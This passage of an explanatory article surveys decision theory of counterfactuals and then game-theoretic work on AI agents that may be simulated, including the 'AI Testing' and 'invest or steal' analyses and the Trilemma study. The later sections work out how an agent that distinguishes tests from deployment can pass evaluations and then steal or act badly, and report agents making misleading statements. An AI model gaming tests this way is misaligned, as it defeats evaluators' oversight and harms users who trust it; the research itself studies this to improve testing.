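Leong's main example is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Strictly speaking, an agent that sees a full box has nothing left to decide, so Leong erases both its choice and the fact that the box is full. Two consistent cases remain: a one-boxer who sees a full box and gets $1,000,000, and a two-boxer who sees an empty one and gets $1,000. Leong concludes that one-boxing is better. The predictor tests a two-boxer by giving it "full" as an input, as in the short program described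 earlier.

The same method solves the five-and-ten problem without exploration. The agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with probability p and the $10 otherwise. Its expected payoff is 10 − 5p, so it chooses p = 0. Leong sees the chicken rule as a trick that lets an agent act as if it had forgotten its choice.

An agent can also erase too much of what it knows. Suppose that after one-boxing it can choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and after two-boxing it can choose between nothing and $10 million. If it forgets that it will choose sensibly later, it can't work out what either option is worth. Leong proposes comparing whole policies that cover all three choices. The best policy that starts with one-boxing pays $1,002,000, and the best that starts with two-boxing pays $10,001,000.

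This method prevents detection by erasing information, much as Stiennon's agent forgot whether it was exploring. But someone has to choose what to erase, and the choice can determine the answer. If we keep the fact that the box is full and erase the predictor's perfect record instead, both options are consistent again, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more. A supporter of causal decision theory (CDT) could defend erasing the record, so the method doesn't settle the dispute between the theories.

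Leong later went further, arguing that social convention at least partly determines which counterfactuals count as valid. On this view, counterfactuals are tools that reasoners construct. Humans evolved to use them, and nobody can explain why they work without using more of them. A commenter also regarded counterfactual reasoning as something people do with their mental models, but argued that a bad choice in Newcomb's problem needn't reveal anything deep about counterfactuals, because the explanation probably lies in the person's education or in how they heard the problem.

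A 2026 proposal is also based on how people reason. A cook is practically certain not to touch the hot stove, but has a detailed idea of what touching it would be like and uses that idea to stay safe. Under the proposal, agents could do the same by treating their hypothetical selves as other people. An agent that can predict what a stranger would do, and what would happen to the stranger as a result, could predict the same things about an imagined version of itself.

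Reasoning about a stranger would help because an agent's knowledge that it won't touch the stove tells it nothing about whether a stranger will. But the stranger has to resemble the agent closely enough for the results to apply, and the closer the resemblance, the more the agent can infer about the stranger from itself. Garrabrant's twins example showed that a proof about an exact copy can be as harmful as a proof about oneself. The proposal's author concedes that explaining how agents come to treat something as external is itself a hard problem.

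### Philosophers on choices that are already settled

Philosophers have reached similar questions by considering people who learn facts that settle what they will do. In *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022), Gallow imagines that you can take either $1 or $100, and that a reliable oracle who sees the future tells you that you will take the $1. Gallow concludes that you should take the $100, because the prophecy doesn't change what you want or what each option would give you.

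Gallow argues that an act can be known in advance without being inevitable, so knowing that you will take the $1 doesn't mean you have no choice. Someone who knows that they will oversleep and miss a meeting can't use this to show that oversleeping is reasonable, because they wouldn't know it if they got up. Similarly, as you reach for the $100, you should become increasingly confident that the oracle was wrong or that you misremember what it told you. Deliberating well can make you lose knowledge of what you will do, so you shouldn't take that knowledge for granted while deliberating.

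Gallow contrasts this with a theory by Reuben Stern, which holds foreknowledge fixed when evaluating each option. Suppose the oracle says that you will take the $100. To evaluate taking the $1, you would have to suppose both that you take only the $1 and that you take only the $100. One repair is to let the supposition that you take the $1 cancel the foreknowledge that you take the $100. But suppose the oracle says only that you will be $100 richer in ten minutes. Taking the $1 doesn't directly contradict that, so under the repaired theory you end up $100 richer either way, and taking the $1 is permissible. To get the right answer, you have to give up everything that depended on your taking the $100.

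Gallow's agent, like the one in the cosmic-ray case, has to explain an act it was sure it wouldn't perform. It concludes that the oracle made a mistake. This conclusion is harmless because $100 is worth the same whether or not the oracle was right. In Troll Bridge, the agent instead concludes that its own logic is unsound, and the troll makes the payoff depend on whether it is.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, considers a bet devised by Arif Ahmed. You are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. You can raise your arm or not, and your payoff depends on the proposition P, that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws guarantee that you won't raise it:

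| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| don't raise it | $1 | −$10 |

If you raise your arm, P must be false and you lose $1. If you don't, P must be true and you win $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that you shouldn't raise your arm. But P is about the past and the laws, which you can't affect, so the usual form of CDT holds P's probability fixed. If that probability is c, raising your arm is worth 11c − 1 and not raising it is worth 11c − 10, so CDT recommends raising it whatever c is.

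CDT goes wrong here because it evaluates raising your arm by holding the past fixed and supposing a tiny violation of the laws just before you act. It therefore counts a $10 win that you know is impossible. Some philosophers would instead hold the laws fixed and alter the whole past, which gives the right answer to this bet. Kment shows that this approach also fails, on a slightly different bet about the past as it actually was and whatever the laws are.

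In Kment's theory, you should evaluate an act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts your decision doesn't affect. This leads to a weighted average of the two standard theories:

U(A) = w × E(A) + (1 − w) × C(A).

Here w is the probability that the unaffected facts determine whether you do A, given that they allow A. E(A) is the value EDT gives A if they determine it, and C(A) is the value CDT gives A if they don't.

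In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and you think you are equally likely to make either choice. If you are certain that the facts your choice doesn't affect determine what you choose, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If you are certain that those facts make one choice only 99.99 per cent likely, the values are $500,000 and $501,000, and you should two-box. Critics find it implausible that such a small difference should matter so much. Kment replies that we should expect the jump. If your choice isn't determined, the unaffected facts allow both options, so you learn nothing new by assuming that they allow one-boxing, whereas if it is determined, you can infer from the same assumption that you will one-box and that the opaque box is therefore probably full.

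The jump matters less to someone who is unsure about determinism. With these numbers, one-boxing is better whenever w is above 1/980. If the predictor is equally accurate either way, this threshold corresponds to a probability of about 0.2 per cent that the unaffected facts determine your choice. So a slight suspicion of determinism is enough to favour one-boxing, just as a slight suspicion of being the predictor's copy was under CDT.

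A deterministic program that knows it is one would have to follow the EDT part of Kment's rule. The rule works while the program is unsure what it will do. Once the program has worked out from its code that it won't do A, it gives probability zero to the unaffected facts that would allow A, and the rule no longer assigns A a value. Taylor's robot is in this position after it simulates its own program.

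Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), asks when an agent needs to suppose something impossible. A counterpossible is a counterfactual with an impossible premise, such as "if 7 were even". FDT seems to need counterpossibles because an agent using it considers what would happen if its decision algorithm had a different output. Kocurek points out that "my decision algorithm" is ambiguous. It can mean the particular function I actually use, which couldn't have had a different output, or whichever function I use, which could have been a different one.

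On the second reading, FDT still recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and the agent doesn't have to suppose anything impossible. Kocurek argues that this reading suits nearly all humans, because they don't know exactly how they make decisions. Schwarz had suggested something similar.

The problem returns for an agent that knows its own algorithm and is certain it would still be using that algorithm whatever the output was. Kocurek notes that this assumption may be reasonable for artificial agents with access to their source code. Taylor's proposal avoids the impossibility by rejecting the assumption. A robot that has read "A" supposes it would have read something else if its output had been different. An agent that won't suppose this has to reason about a program whose output contradicts its code.

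Kocurek thinks that reasoning from impossible suppositions can be made coherent. Schwarz had worried that supposing a contradiction would break the laws of probability, since a statement and its negation might both get probability 1. Kocurek separates the logical words the agent uses within its supposition from those a theorist uses to describe the agent. Within the supposition, "not" may have an unusual meaning, so the agent can give probability 1 to both "S" and "not S". In the theorist's language, the probabilities of S and its ordinary negation still add up to 1. Supposing something impossible then amounts to reinterpreting the terms that describe it and asking what would be true on the new interpretation.

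This answers the objection about probability, but the agent still has to choose an interpretation. A robot that supposes A outputs Y could reinterpret "A", "outputs" or the arithmetic that connects them, and might get a different payoff each time. Kocurek acknowledges that only some reinterpretations are reasonable, that these vary with context, and that the problem of counterpossibles remains in this sense.

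## Games in which players may be simulations, 2022 to 2026

Running a copy of an agent avoids supposing anything impossible, but the copy may be able to tell that it is a copy. In 2022, Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld pointed out that an AI agent can be fundamentally unsure whether it is in a simulation if the simulation resembles its usual surroundings. Game theorists have since built this uncertainty into formal games. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate another to learn what the other will do. Later papers examine how an agent should act if it may itself be the simulation.

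### One information set for the test and the real case

Game theorists draw a game as a tree that branches at every decision and chance event. An information set is a group of decision points that a player can't tell apart, so the player has to follow the same rule at all of them. A card player, for example, has one information set for all the hands an opponent might hold.

A player with perfect recall remembers everything it has seen and done. Under imperfect recall, an information set can contain points that the player reached after different observations or actions of its own. Absentmindedness is the special case in which a single path through the game tree reaches the same information set more than once. For example, a driver is absentminded if they have to leave the motorway at the second of two identical exits and can't remember whether they have passed the first.

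Testing an AI before deploying it has the same structure. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, describe an evaluator who runs one copy of an AI and then decides whether to deploy a second. If the AI can't distinguish testing from deployment, both decisions belong to one information set. This is equivalent to the AI forgetting the test, because an AI that could remember it would know it was deployed if it had the memory and being tested if it didn't. If the AI can tell the two apart, the information set splits, and the AI can choose a separate action for each part. The borrower's program in the lender example gained its two unfaithful policies in the same way.

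The model also covers separate copies that each run once. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) counts it as imperfect recall when one copy of an agent doesn't know what another copy just knew. Saying only that the agent lacks some information would give the wrong predictions. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that a single agent with perfect recall never has a strict reason to randomise, however little it can observe. An agent with imperfect recall sometimes does.

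### An agent that can invest or steal

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, give a short example. An AI agent manages a user's money. It gets 1 if it invests the money and 3 if it steals it. The user first runs the agent once in a simulation, and if it steals there, the user never hands over the money and the agent gets 0. The agent can't tell the simulation from reality, so it steals with the same probability p in both. It gets past the test with probability 1 − p, and the real choice is then worth (1 − p) × 1 + p × 3 = 1 + 2p. Its expected payoff is

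(1 − p)(1 + 2p) = 1 + p − 2p².

An agent that cannot tell whether it is in the simulation has the highest expected payoff, 9/8, when it steals with probability p = 1/4. It gets 1 if it always invests, and 0 if it always steals, because then it never passes the test. An agent that can tell the difference invests in the simulation, steals in reality and gets 3.

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) defines the value of recall as the ratio of a player's payoff when it remembers more to its payoff in the original game with imperfect recall. Here the payoffs are 3 and 9/8, so the ratio is about 2.67. All of the extra payoff comes from stealing that the test was supposed to prevent.

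The calculation assumes a whole policy chosen in advance, as an updateless agent would choose it. A causal reasoner in the middle of the game can reach the same answer by thirding. Suppose it usually steals with probability 1/4. It always faces the choice in the simulation and faces it in reality three times out of four, so the odds that it is in the simulation are 4 to 3. In the simulation, investing leads to a real choice worth 1.5, and stealing leads to nothing. In reality, investing is worth 1 and stealing is worth 3. The expected value of investing is therefore 4/7 × 1.5 + 3/7 × 1 = 9/7, and that of stealing is 3/7 × 3, which is also 9/7, so the agent has no reason to change its policy.

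Tewolde and colleagues also describe the problem as a game between two teammates. Chance secretly decides which of them acts in the simulation and which acts in reality. If the teammates could agree on different policies, one would always invest and the other would always steal. They would succeed half the time and average 3/2. Two copies of one program can't choose different policies like this because neither can tell which copy it is, so the model must require both teammates to steal with the same probability.

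More tests discourage stealing quickly. With n tests, the expected payoff is (1 − p)ⁿ(1 + 2p), and the best policies are:

| Number of tests | Best probability of stealing | Payoff | Payoff if the agent can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 9/8 | 3 |
| 2 or more | 0 | 1 | 3 |

More generally, if stealing pays b times as much as investing, b − 1 tests are enough to make an agent that can't recognise them always invest, but no number of tests affects an agent that can recognise them all.

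An agent that recognises only some tests benefits at a much lower detection rate here than in Newcomb's problem. Suppose there is one simulated test, and the agent recognises it with probability d. If it recognises the test, it invests. If it notices nothing, its best probability of stealing is (1 + d)/(4(1 − d)), which reaches 1 when d is 0.6. The corresponding threshold for a causal reasoner in Newcomb's problem was 0.999.

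Suppose instead that the agent never recognises the simulation but recognises reality with probability g. If g is at least 1/4, its best policy is to steal when it is sure the situation is real and invest otherwise. It then passes every test, however many there are, and steals in at least a quarter of real cases. An agent that recognised nothing would fail a single test a quarter of the time, so the tester would learn more from testing that agent.

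### Computing the best policy in larger problems

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first benchmark of problems of this kind. It contains 61 problems, 20 of which involve testing an agent in simulation. The agent can act well or badly, and acting badly in a test ends the game, by default with a payoff of 0. According to the paper, such tests screen out agents that act badly with some probability, since each extra test makes such an agent less likely to get through. They also deter agents that would prefer to act badly, as in the table above.

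In their simplest illustration, acting badly in deployment pays the agent 10 and acting well pays 1. The tester runs a test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, runs a second with probability 4/5. There are therefore no tests with probability 1/5, one with probability 4/25 and two with probability 16/25. If the agent acts well with probability g, its expected payoff is

(1/5 + 4g/25 + 16g²/25) × (10 − 9g).

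The best value of g is about 0.55, which gives a payoff of about 2.43. An agent that recognised the tests would get 10. Two possible tests are too few here to make the agent always behave well, because acting badly gives ten times the payoff.

This example has a second stable policy, which is to always act badly and yields 2. Suppose an agent following it considers acting well just once. If there are no tests, it loses 9, for an expected loss of 1/5 × 9 = 1.8. If there is exactly one test, it passes and then gets 10 by acting badly in deployment, for an expected gain of 4/25 × 10 = 1.6. If there are two tests, it passes the first and fails the second, so nothing changes. The expected loss is larger than the expected gain, so the agent goes on acting badly. To reach the better policy, it would have to change its behaviour at all its decision points together.

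Tewolde and colleagues call a policy a CDT equilibrium if the agent can't gain by deviating from it just once. They search for these equilibria because finding the best policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every large case. They ran seven fast search methods from 12 random starting points each. On all 20 simulation problems, the largest with about four million nodes in its tree, the seven methods reached the same typical payoff to two decimal places. A slower commercial program that can guarantee it has found the best policy finished on eight of the problems and confirmed the payoff each time. On a problem with about 34,000 nodes, the program took an hour and 42 minutes, while the quickest of the seven methods took 2.5 seconds.

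The agreement suggests that these methods seldom get stuck in poor equilibria like the one above on testing problems, although nobody has confirmed the best payoff for the 12 larger problems. The tables list the agent's payoffs but not how often it acts badly once deployed, which a tester would probably care about more.

The benchmark also includes tests in several scenarios, such as driving in a city, on a motorway and in bad weather. The agent can tell the scenarios apart but can't tell whether it is being tested or deployed. It may behave well in one scenario only so that it will be deployed and can act badly in another. Its good behaviour is then accurate evidence of how it will act in the first scenario, but reveals little about its intentions in others.

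### Two players who watch themselves play

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies two players who both learn from simulations and respond to them, whereas the tester's behaviour in the earlier problems is fixed. The players face the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector, and 0 for a lone cooperator. A device uses their source code to simulate them playing against each other and shows them the result before they play for real. All the players, including the simulated ones, care only about the real payoffs.

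Suppose first that the simulated players can't run simulations themselves. Only real players then see a simulation, so all players can tell whether they are real. A real player knows that their choice can't influence their opponent's, so they defect whatever the simulation showed. The simulated players' choices therefore have no effect either. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome, so the simulation can't build trust.

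Now suppose that the simulated players have a device too, and so do the players in their simulation, and so on. To stop this from going on for ever, the device refuses to run a simulation with some small probability, such as 1 per cent. If p is the probability that it agrees, the program is:

```
history(A, B, p):
    with probability p:  below = history(A, B, p)
    otherwise:           below = empty list
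    add the pair (A(below), B(below)) to the end of below
    return below

payoffs(A, B, p):
    h = history(A, B, p)
    return the payoffs for the last pair in h
```

A and B are the players' programs. Each receives a list of everything that happened in the simulations below it, but is not told whether there is another level above. Only the last pair of actions is real. A player who sees 30 simulations could be real or in the 31st simulation of a longer series.

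### Why this is a repeated game in reverse

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to playing the original game over and over. The deepest simulation finishes first, so its players have no earlier results to look at, like players in the first round. The players one level up see one earlier result, like players in the second round, and the real players act last. The nested simulations are therefore the same as a repeated game in which only the final round counts and nobody knows which round is final.

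Counting only the final round's payoff makes no difference on average. If the rounds are numbered from 0, the probability that round t is the last is pᵗ(1 − p). In an ordinary infinitely repeated game, players may discount the future by giving each round p times the weight of the one before. If the weights add up to 1, round t also has weight pᵗ(1 − p). Any pair of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games, so they have the same equilibria.

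Cooperation can now be an equilibrium. Suppose both players use grim trigger, which means cooperating until they see a defection below them and defecting from then on. Consider a player who has seen only cooperation:

1. If the player cooperates, everyone above does the same, and the real payoff is 2.
2. If the player defects and is real, which has probability 1 − p, the payoff is 3.
3. If the player defects and is simulated, everyone above sees this and defects, and the real payoff is 1.

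Defecting is therefore worth 3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p, which is no better than 2 when p is at least 1/2. At p = 1/2 the device runs one simulation on average, the same number as the device that failed to produce cooperation. But with this device, a player who sees a simulation no longer knows that they are real.

This doesn't require the players to accept one-boxing or any other disputed view in decision theory. A simulated player's choice causally affects the real outcome, because the players above see it. Kovarik and colleagues contrast their game with a 2004 thought experiment by Adam Elga, in which someone gets "Dr. Evil" to cooperate by threatening to torture his simulated copies. That threat has no effect on an agent that cares only about the real world, but such an agent can still have a reason to cooperate in Kovarik and colleagues' game.

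Grim trigger can also sustain cooperation when players detect many of the simulations. Suppose simulated players recognise their situation with probability d, and real players never notice anything unusual. For a player who notices nothing, the odds of being real are (1 − p) to p(1 − d). Defecting gains 1 if the player is real and loses 1 if not, so cooperation remains an equilibrium when p(1 − d) is at least 1 − p. If p is 0.99, players can recognise almost 99 per cent of simulations and still cooperate when they are real. But if real players can always tell that they are real, they defect, and the simulations no longer sustain cooperation.

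A known limit on the number of simulations has the same effect. If everyone knows that the device never runs more than three, players who see three simulations know that they are real, so they defect. Players who see two know that those who see three will defect regardless, so they have no reason to cooperate either. The same reasoning applies to players who see one or none, so cooperation fails at every level even though only the players who see three can tell that they are real. Kovarik and colleagues show that such a limit turns the game into a finitely repeated one, where the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is to always defect. An uncertain limit can avoid this, for instance if a human operator has to pull a lever for every simulation and may lose patience at any time.

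Cooperation is only one of the possible equilibria. By a folk theorem, if p is high enough, the players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the others could force them down to. For example, one player could use the threat in grim trigger to demand that the other accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations below is divisible by 10. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to help in practice, because people would have to agree to hand their decision to a program that the device can simulate, and would do so only if they expected to gain. That seems reasonable when refusing leaves everyone where they started, but less so if one party can punish the other for refusing.

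Players can also simulate each other separately. A program that Oesterheld published in 2019 cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies what it does. When both players use it, the small probability of cooperating outright stops the chain of simulations, as the device's refusals do. Kovarik and colleagues note that this approach supports a narrower range of cooperative outcomes than joint simulation.

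### What a player should believe about its position

The equivalence holds when the two games are compared from the outside, but a player inside might disagree about the odds, since halfing and thirding can give an absentminded agent different probabilities. In the nested game, however, players are absentminded only until they see how many simulations lie below them. They see this number before they act, and all players who act after seeing a given number are at the same level.

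Kovarik and colleagues use this to prove that a player should believe with probability pⁿ(1 − p) that it is n levels away from reality, however many simulations it has seen. If p is 0.99, the player has a 1 per cent chance of being real whether it has seen 50 simulations or none. A player in a repeated game assigns the same probability to there being exactly n more rounds, so the two kinds of player weigh the future in the same way.

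Thirding and one version of halfing both give this result, but another version of halfing does not. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an ordinary game lasts one round or two, and a player sees that it is in the first round. The other version then gives a probability of only 1/3 to a second round, although the player has seen no evidence for a shorter game. That seems to be a reason to reject that version rather than the equivalence.

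### Could a simulation be impossible to recognise?

Everything so far assumes that simulated players can't tell that they are simulated, or at least often fail to. One might object that a computer can't simulate consciousness, so a conscious agent always knows that it is real. Kovarik and colleagues reply that an AI agent already runs on a computer and receives information about its surroundings as a stream of bits, so a simulation could in principle give it the same bits. In the earlier notation, the agent is then a function of x alone, because it never receives s.

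They add that the objection would not matter much even if it were right about conscious machines. People routinely test many simpler programs without the programs detecting it, and a programmer could easily add rules that make such a program account for the possibility that it is in a test. The useful question is which agents someone can simulate without the agent being able to tell, and whether any of them is capable enough for the task. An AI agent in this position may know exactly how the world works and what the simulations are for, and be unsure only which instance it is, whereas a human who discovered that they were in a simulation would have to revise their whole picture of the world.

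The other, practical objection is that a capable agent might pick an experiment at random and find something the simulation's designer didn't anticipate. Kovarik and colleagues take this more seriously, and use two versions of an example to show when it applies. Two people would each give generously to a charity if the other did, but each worries that the other won't. Both authorise a trusted third party to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf, and each gives her a program that takes a list of numbers and returns an amount. She runs the nested simulations and donates the amounts from the top level. The programs receive only the list, so unless her computer has a security flaw, none of them can determine whether the amount it returns will actually be donated.

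In the other version, the programs have to make the donations themselves through their owners' online bank accounts, so the third party would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems. Kovarik and colleagues think it plausible that simulation gets sharply harder the more the agent interacts with the world. The donation example works because the decision needs almost no information, so it is of little use for understanding agents that browse, trade or negotiate. For these cases, Kovarik and colleagues suggest designing agents that can prove to others that they won't notice the difference between a simulation and reality, but they don't say how to do this.

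Some current AI agents suspect that their surroundings are artificial, but it is less clear that this changes how they act. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, put AI agents in a simulated company, where the agents of two employees had to divide work without revealing that both employees refused to work with a certain colleague. Other agents pressed them for their reasons. In 70 runs with seven open-weight models, an AI judge checked the written reasoning of these 140 agents for signs of suspicion. It found that 41 suspected someone had constructed the situation, ten noticed only that the environment was simulated, for example from the way its clock ran, and 89 voiced no awareness of either. Of the 41, 34 (83 per cent) made false or misleading statements, compared with 66 of the 89 (74 per cent). The odds ratio between these two groups is 1.7, but most of the gap arises because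 two DeepSeek models supplied 31 of the 41 suspicious agents, and these models deceived at similar rates whether or not they were suspicious. Taraz and colleagues conclude that the data rule out a large effect but not a modest one. The comparison misses any suspicion that the agents didn't write down. The agents' deployment also didn't depend on their answers in this scenario, so they had less reason to behave differently in a test than the agent that could invest or steal.
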